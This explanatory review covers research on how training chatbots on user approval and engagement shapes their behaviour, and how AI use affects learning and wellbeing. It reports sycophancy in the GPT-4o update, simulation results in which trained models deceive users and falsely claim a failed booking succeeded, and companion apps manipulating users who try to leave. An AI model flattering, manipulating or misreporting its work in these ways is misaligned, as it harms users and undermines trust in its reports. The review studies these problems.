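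These results all depend on simulated users whose tastes the researchers chose. The experiments show what training does with such ratings, but not how many real people would give a chatbot a good rating for encouraging them to relapse. Williams and colleagues call their own advice setting unrealistic. The booking result needs the weakest assumption, since users can't see a failed tool call and most would rather hear that their ticket is booked. It resembles the false claim about the 8K television in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. That makes it more credible that training on ratings can teach models to mislead people, but the evidence that they single out vulnerable users still comes only from simulations.

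### The GPT-4o update

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

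OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published guidelines and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It did not publish an experiment with the thumbs data removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from that signal.

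Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use. These results looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it.

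The user test could not have been an independent check on the thumbs signal, because it also relied partly on user ratings. If people rate a flattering model more highly, then training on ratings will produce flattery, and the flattering model will score well on a test based on ratings. There was no automated test for sycophancy, so the expert testers' doubts were the only warning sign that OpenAI describes.

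OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people come to regret within weeks, but it would not catch advice that left them worse off without their ever realising it.

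### Whether people approve of what helps them

This matters because people may not reliably give higher ratings to replies that do them good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where they don't. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the study used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, without anyone reading them. The tool looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, hand their moral judgements over to the AI, or let it take decisions that should reflect their own values. Sharma and colleagues call this *disempowerment potential*. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

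They then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted on the AI's words and been harmed, for example by sending a partner or relative a message it had written and later saying things like "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, were still rated above average. People who have come to believe a conspiracy theory generally haven't noticed the harm, so they don't mark the conversation down.

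The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A person who asks for a script may be pleased because they got what they wanted. They may also be right to be pleased, since help with wording a difficult message can be a kindness to someone who knows what they want to say. The classification measures risk, so a high rating for a risky conversation isn't always a mistake. It also doesn't count ordinary delegation as disempowering. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

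A company also doesn't have to train its models directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among increasing numbers of them. The share of disempowering replies changed little, so the reward model neither reinforced users' apparent preference for such replies nor did much to counteract it.

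These figures can't show whether the AI's behaviour caused the approval, because people choose which conversations to have and which to rate. Experiments can test this, and *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in all. In two of them, participants imagined being someone who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong in a dispute and had been told that they were. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

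In all three, people who got the sycophantic advice felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live chat, the groups differed by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale for feeling right and by 0.49 on one for willingness to repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of letters from the non-sycophantic group contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50 percent from the sycophantic group.

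People also rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9 to 15 percent higher, and in the live chat they said they were 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions. Participants trusted advice less when it was labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

It's less clear how much of the effect comes from flattery. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, one chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Neither was instructed to work out who was right. With no neutral chatbot for comparison, the difference could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic. (The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as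 agreement.) Nobody had judged the real conflicts either, and someone who has been treated badly may have nothing to apologise for. The Reddit disputes had been judged, but participants only imagined being in them.

The finding about approval is easier to interpret. Two chatbots gave opposite verdicts regardless of the facts, and people rated the one that took their side as better. Using those ratings as a reward would have trained a model to take the user's side.

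Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed people's actions 49 percent more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The tests date from March to August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of those models. The results show that sycophancy was widespread at the time, but not that training on approval caused it, since a model could also learn it from the text it was trained to predict.

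### When the user says goodbye

Approval and engagement can also move in opposite directions. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, ending each conversation with a goodbye and recording the app's response.

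| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 percent. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, some said the companion would suffer, and some hinted at something interesting to come. Others described the character physically holding the user back. De Freitas says in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was much larger than the team had expected.

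To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on those in the apps. All five kept people chatting for longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who saw it stayed about 80 seconds longer than those who got the polite farewell (98 seconds on average, compared with 16) and sent an average of 3.6 messages after their goodbye, compared with 0.23. The paper reports this as up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is large mainly because people who got the polite farewell hardly wrote anything.

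The extra time did not come from enjoyment. In a second experiment with the "one more thing" message, people who saw it were more curious than the control group but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative message, and in about three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users were being polite to the chatbot. All of these messages count as engagement in a company's logs.

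Such tactics can drive users away, but this depends on whether people notice what is happening. In the last experiment, participants read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 for the reply in which the character grabbed the user's arm and 46 for a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" message, which kept people longest, averaged 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. A developer that watched for complaints and cancellations would therefore see no reason to remove it.

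These participants were paid and were instructed to say goodbye, so people who really need to leave might behave differently. The study also didn't measure whether the tactics bring people back the next day or how they affect wellbeing. Long-term use of companions is a separate question from a minute's delay in ending a chat.

### What developers intend

Some developers deliberately seek engagement. Irvine and colleagues say they set out to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". This goal is not bad in itself, since language tutors also want their students to come back.

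OpenAI says it did not intend to make ChatGPT flatter people, and its published guidelines discouraged flattery. User approval was one of several rewards used in training, and the resulting update was bad enough that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI considers engagement before a launch, when its tests include patterns of use, but it does not list time spent among the rewards it trains on. Sharma and colleagues write that developers now often train on examples generated from written principles as well as on human feedback, which remains central.

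The goodbye messages are harder to classify. De Freitas and colleagues argue that companies have a motive to keep people talking, because most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But the researchers saw only the apps' replies, not what caused them. A clingy reply might come from an instruction in the system prompt, a reward for long conversations, the fiction in a model's training data, where lovers often beg each other to stay, or the users who write many of the characters on these apps.

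Retention training alone doesn't explain the pattern. Chai, the only company here known to have trained a reward model for retention, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps where any was found. Its methods may have changed since 2023, so this isn't strong evidence that such training is harmless. To find the cause, researchers would need to see the companies' system prompts and reward data, or compare the same model before and after training on engagement.

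## How ready answers affect what people can do alone

Unlike flattery or clingy goodbyes, answers are something users ask chatbots for. An answer gets the task done and usually pleases the user. The idea that it teaches nothing was only an assumption in the fractions example. Several trials have tested this assumption by giving an AI to some people but not others, then having everyone work alone.

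### A school trial with two chatbots

One of the largest experiments took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It involved nearly a thousand students and used OpenAI's GPT-4. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned about fifty maths classes to three groups, as they describe in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (a later version appeared in PNAS in 2025). Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards grades.

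The three groups differed only in what they could use during practice. The control group had books and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, and the third had GPT Tutor, the same window with a much longer system prompt.

One practice problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. GPT Base's prompt contained the problem and told the model to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully, so students who asked for an answer usually got one. GPT Tutor's prompt told the model never to give the full solution, to ask what the student had tried, and to start with small hints. It also contained the correct answer, the steps to reach it and a likely mistake (reading the slope as 2 instead of 2/3), all supplied by teachers.

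| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

In practice, students using GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, which used a textbook, and students using GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, or about 0.2 standard deviations, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly 3 to 30 percent. The GPT Tutor group avoided nearly all of this loss but did no better on the exam than the control group, despite its much higher practice scores.

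Judging by practice marks, the school would therefore have concluded that both chatbots were working. Asking the students would not have helped much either. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and copied its answers. They also checked whether its wrong answers explained some of the harm. When they asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. About 42 percent of its answers contained a reasoning error and 8 percent an arithmetic error. If these errors had misled students, students should have done worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors.

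For a problem that GPT Base always answered correctly, the study's estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding the estimated effects of both kinds of error, at their average rates, brings the loss to about 5.5 points. If these estimates are right, errors account for roughly a third of the harm, but neither part of the estimate is precise.

GPT Base's errors also explain most of the gap between the two chatbots during practice. On problems it always got right, GPT Base raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor. A newer model that made fewer mistakes would presumably have led to higher practice scores, giving teachers even less reason to suspect a problem.

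GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, because it had the correct answers and it withheld them. The trial can't show how much each difference helped protect students' exam scores.

### Answers that are always right

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with fraction problems, the assistant, based on GPT-5, had the correct solution to every problem in its prompt. The participants were American adults recruited online. In the first experiment, some had the assistant for 12 problems and could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and they did three more problems alone. The control group did the same 15 problems without help. Everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake and could skip problems, and pay did not depend on correct answers.

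| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. In the extreme case where none of the removed people could have solved any test problems, including them would eliminate the gap.

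The second experiment fixed this by first testing everyone on three easy problems and excluding people based on their results, which removed 41 from each group. The control group also had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, which was removed before the final problems so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The smaller figure is more trustworthy and, at 0.19 standard deviations, is about the same size as the Turkish loss. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

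In the third experiment, people answered five reading questions with or without the assistant, then three more alone. The gap between the groups was 13 points, and the AI group skipped significantly more questions. Answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips, because that is too little time to read the passage.

The skipping results are the basis for the paper's claim that AI makes people less persistent, but skipping explains less than half of the difference in scores. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 82 percent in the first experiment, 79 and 83 percent in the second, and 83 and 90 percent in the third. People also have more reason to skip a problem they find harder, so skipping doesn't measure motivation alone, although the paper treats it as if it did.

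These experiments show that people can do worse on their own after using an assistant, even when its answers are correct. They are less convincing as evidence that people lost a skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems by themselves, so they may have been better warmed up.

### New tools and new subjects

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how 52 programmers learned Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Trio helps programmers write software that does several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of the programmers had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all of the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

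The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The difference of 0.74 standard deviations is much larger than in the fraction problems or the Turkish exam, though the trial was too small to estimate it precisely. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, a skill people need to check AI-written code. InfoQ describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The control group did better at every level of experience.

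The assistant didn't save much time either. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, but four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

The conditions encouraged people to delegate, because the researchers paid a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. An employee with a deadline might behave the same way, but someone who had set aside an afternoon to learn Trio might not.

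A trial by Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye, summarised in the blog review *The Answer Machine*, found a similar pattern among 583 university students in 12 analytics courses. During practice, students with standard ChatGPT scored about 7 points higher than students with a search engine, but on a paper exam without tools they scored about 4 points lower. Another group used the same model, prompted in roughly 200 words to break problems down and supply background knowledge but not the final answer. That group scored about 9 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group. According to the review, the benefit was still present weeks later.

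Students in this trial said they preferred the guided version, but they used the standard one 12.9 percent more often. A company that compared the two by usage would have chosen the version that produced lower exam scores. The guided version helped students less if they didn't already know something about the course, as Bjork and Bjork's condition for desirable difficulties would predict.

### Where access to AI did no harm

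The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms could use AI and were given a ChatGPT account, while those in the other half were forbidden to use AI. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay, again without help. They had not been told that there would be more tests.

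On the first test, the control group got 56 percent of questions right, and the group with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, the AI group led by 3.9 points. Its new essays were also somewhat better. These later differences are weaker evidence than the first. If AI made no difference, a test gap that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, and an essay gap as large as the one found would occur about 8 percent of the time.

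The first test has a different weakness, because more students in the AI group broke its rules. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so this problem doesn't affect the later results.

Several things could explain why these students gained while the Turkish students lost. These students mostly used ChatGPT to explain ideas, and only about 29 percent of the group with access had it draft any text. They also needed to learn facts and explanations, which a chatbot can supply directly, while a maths exam requires carrying out a procedure. Nearly everyone used the full 35 minutes, so any time that AI saved on writing went mostly into reading and searching. Incentives alone can't explain the difference. The students writing essays knew that a test would follow and earned lottery tickets for correct answers,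 but the Turkish students also had an exam that counted.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in test scores. This is reassuring about AI in general, but many experiments in this field use specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about a chatbot that simply answers.

In *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield taught the same semester-long economics course to two groups, one of which could use AI and was trained to use it. Supervised exam scores were about the same, with no detectable difference between the groups, and the AI group was more engaged in class activities. With only 29 and 28 students in the groups, the study could have missed an effect as large as the one in Turkey.

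The biggest positive result is easy to misread. It comes from *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. In November 2025, the students had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how the university shop could reach more alumni. Some classes had access to ChatGPT, some received a short training in causal reasoning, some had both, and a control group had neither. The control group scored about 2.1 on a five-point scale, and access to ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points.

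The students had ChatGPT while they wrote and were not tested later without it, so this is a gain in task score. The researchers also counted ideas, measured how varied they were and compared the advice with that of three experts, but all of these measures came from the same assisted texts. They write that they cannot tell whether students acquired knowledge or only "output they procured". OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents the trial as evidence of what students gain from ChatGPT and says they weren't simply handing over the assignment, but the researchers say their design does not trace the thinking behind the answers.

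Trained students more often explained why an idea should work and when it might fail, even when they had ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep using a skill when a tool could do the work. But the students had learned the method minutes earlier, and the researchers had asked them to apply it. The trial doesn't show whether they would still use it months later in another course.

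The better advice is still useful to someone like a shop manager who needs a marketing plan by Friday and has no reason to care whether writing it teaches them anything.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

Within the groups that had AI, people who asked for explanations generally did better afterwards than people who asked for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and these people later solved 65 percent of the problems when working alone. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77 percent. They avoided the loss, but the result gives no sign that the hints taught them anything extra.

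People chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in their results may not be due entirely to how they used it. Those who ignored it solved 89 percent of the problems, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had used any AI. All the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy questions. The people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true, to a lesser extent, of those who asked for hints.

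Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent on the quiz, and seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, close to the control group. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they had the highest average, 86 percent. Their approach is appealing because it could give people both the finished task and the skill, but two people are a very small sample.

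People who asked for help on more than 40 percent of Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who had never asked. Light users did about as well as similar non-users. The researchers matched people on their accuracy and speed before help was available. This is better than comparing them directly, but it can't rule out that some people asked for help more often because they were finding the puzzles harder to learn.

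In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's in the first session. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than anyone else's. However, this group included fewer than ten people, only 9 percent of those who used AI.

These comparisons all show the same pattern, but each relies on people's own choices. The trials that randomly assigned different versions of a chatbot are stronger evidence. In both the trial in Turkey and the one in the analytics courses, students did better on the exam when the prompt told the model to withhold the answer.

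### Why people might learn less

The most straightforward explanation, and the one that Bjork and Bjork's theory predicts, is that people skip the work that would have taught them, such as recalling the method. The trials contain a good deal of evidence that people did skip work:

- In Turkey, slips in arithmetic lowered practice scores about as much as errors of reasoning did, although students should find arithmetic slips easier to spot. This suggests that many copied without checking.
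- In the coding trial, the control group ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be why the gap was widest on debugging.
- In the logic puzzles, people without AI spent 95 percent of their time working alone. People who could ask for one position spent 85 percent, and only 65 percent on the puzzles where they asked.

The comparisons between prompts come closest to testing this explanation because the prompts changed how much of the work students had to do, but they also changed other things, such as how much background the chatbot supplied. No trial here separated the effect of recall from that of effort in general, for example by showing everyone the answer and then having half of them reproduce it from memory.

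Liu and colleagues also suggest two reasons why people give up. One is that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so two minutes of working alone starts to feel long. The experiments did not test this, which would require asking people how long they expected a problem to take or timing how long they tried before skipping it. People might also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant or saw no reason to work harder for the same pay.

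The other suggestion is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, and so give up too early. Several trials measured how well people judged themselves, with mixed results. The Turkish students overestimated how much the chatbots had helped. In the logic puzzles, weaker participants who could ask for three positions were more confident than stronger ones that they had found a strategy, but did much worse afterwards. But in the coding trial, the control group correctly reported learning more. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI estimated that it had raised their later test scores by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9, while those who had not been allowed it expected a gain of 25.5. None of these studies tested whether misjudging one's ability leads to giving up or learning less.

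### Later tests and longer use

Most of the losses appeared on tests taken minutes after people lost access to the AI. Some of the effect Liu and colleagues found could be a reaction to losing the assistant without warning, which rarely happens outside an experiment. Surprise is a less likely explanation in the study in Turkey, where every session ended with an exam.

An immediate test is also a poor guide to lasting learning, as the experiments on rereading and recall showed. The Turkish students' loss might have faded once they revised for their finals, or grown if the control group's harder practice helped them more later. At Middlebury, the benefit of AI roughly halved in a week, though the change was within the margin of error. Longer trials exist, including a 12-week trial of chess training, but few compare an ordinary chatbot with no AI and then test people after a delay.

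The online experiments also recruited people who had little reason to learn. Someone paid a few dollars to work through fractions is in much the same position as the cook, and can sensibly copy the answers to finish. The results show what such people can do afterwards, but a motivated student might use the assistant differently.

The longest study, a 2026 working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, followed 26,811 pupils in Chinese secondary schools for 30 months, according to the news site PPC Land. With generative AI, homework scores rose by 18 percent and homework time fell by roughly a third, but scores on closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. The pupils chose to take up AI themselves, so something else, such as their interest in school, may have changed at the same time. Contractor and Reyes note that the exam losses were concentrated among the pupils who finished their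 homework fastest. Those who used AI but spent as long on their homework as other pupils scored just as well in exams.

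## How use and attachment relate to wellbeing

The effect of chatbots on wellbeing is harder to test than their effect on exam scores. Much of the evidence is correlational, but a few trials randomly assign people to different chatbots or to go without one for a while.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first long trials, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally responsive voice. They also randomly assigned the topic. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal prompt each day (such as "Help me reflect on what I am most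 grateful for in my life"), and some got an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, how much people socialised with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot (for example, distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life).

People assigned the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40 percent longer than the 4.4 minutes for people using text. People with the professional voice averaged 5.6 minutes. But the revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on psychosocial outcomes. OpenAI also reports that the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes. The difference in use was less than two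 minutes a day, though, so the trial can't show what would happen with a product that added an hour.

The first version of the paper reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. Those comparisons held daily time constant, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. Five minutes a day was less than average for the expressive voice but more than average for text, so comparing people who spent that long means comparing somewhat different kinds of people.

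The trial's best-known finding is that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. They also reported more problematic use. This is only a correlation, because no one was assigned a number of minutes, and even the heaviest user averaged only about 28 minutes a day. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

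Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all conditions over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the cause could have been the chatbot, the holidays or the time of year.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it back

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while liking it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people has this effect.

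They needed versions of a chatbot that differed in friendliness and as little else as possible. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes the model's replies in a chosen direction when it is added to the model's own:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's internal representation, *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the model's replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confidences, and expressions of personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 its replies were cold and formal, and at λ = 0 they were the same as usual. The method let the researchers increase the steering strength in even steps. Participants could not easily override the steering by talking to the model, whereas they can sometimes override a system prompt that way.

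For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each person was randomly assigned one of five strengths, a topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and a model with or without access to their earlier chats.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 11 points higher in the first session, 4 points higher by the twentieth |
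| How likeable it was | 5.4 points higher on average |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health after four weeks | No detectable difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

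The points are on scales from 0 to 100. The emotional health score combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health score combines measures of loneliness and social connection.

The warm versions lost much of their appeal relative to the cold ones within a month, partly because people tired of them and partly because people grew to like the cold versions more. Sadness at parting rose in every condition, slightly faster with the warm versions, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined. The effects on both liking and attachment peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and the most intense version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as λ = 0.28, fairly close to that peak.

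The evidence on wanting is a little less clear than the evidence on liking. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, the researchers gave people the option of taking extra time to say goodbye to it, and 44 percent did. Those people had reported much more sadness at parting, so the choice probably reflects real attachment. But the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than the cold ones, because the coldest version also produced a lot of them.

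About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when a warm version is combined with emotional topics. Everyone in the study fell into one of four patterns, so a mild trend was presumably enough to place someone in this group, which is far from a diagnosis of dependency.

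Using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health. The margin of error was only about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, so any benefit or harm to the average person was probably small. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, by about 2.5 points more than after a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. The study compared two kinds of chatbot, so it does not show whether either was better than having none.

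The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who had discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people from another study who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group was no worse off than these people, and the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took the place of something more useful. This explanation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the studies. The participants were ordinary adults given topics to discuss, and someone who seeks out a chatbot in a crisis may respond differently.

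The warm versions' lead in engagingness was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth, so first-session ratings overstated how much people would keep enjoying them. A developer who collects ratings only from short, separate conversations would therefore choose a warmer model than its regular users come to prefer. The warmth also did not improve people's health, and even ratings from the twentieth session would not have shown this.

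### Deliberate use and feeling capable

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users of its own assistant, Claude, in March 2026 and compared their answers with records of their everyday use. In September, 624 of them answered again. They rated their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew their own mind, and their relationships.

*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long summary of the results on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that time spent, active days, number of conversations and months as a user on Claude's main app had almost no relation to any of the four ratings. Even the heaviest 1 percent of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing, though that group was small. People who spent more time with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives and felt slightly more capable. Income could explain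 this, since well-paid people may both use the tool more and be happier with their lives.

*Intentionality*, meaning whether people used AI on purpose and felt in control of how much they used it, did correlate with wellbeing. The correlations were modest, at 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 13 percent for self-knowledge and 3 percent for life satisfaction. The links with capability and life satisfaction weakened when Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything.

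Intentionality is harder to interpret than minutes of use because it is also the user's own opinion. People who feel in charge of their lives will probably say they are in charge of their AI use as well. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open it by reflex when they could have asked a friend. In both cases, wellbeing would be affecting use. Most users considered themselves deliberate, but 38 percent said they sometimes turned to AI out of habit rather than need. Over the six months, people became less likely to agree that their use was a deliberate choice and that they could control it, although the overall intentionality score did not change significantly.

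Of the four ratings, only capability changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Both figures come from the same 624 people, so the fall is not due to different people answering in September. The largest drop was in people's agreement that they were still gaining knowledge and skills. Among people aged 18 to 24, capability fell by 0.27, three times the average. In Anthropic's interviews about skills, a quarter of that age group described at least one skill getting worse, compared with 7 percent of people aged 45 and over.

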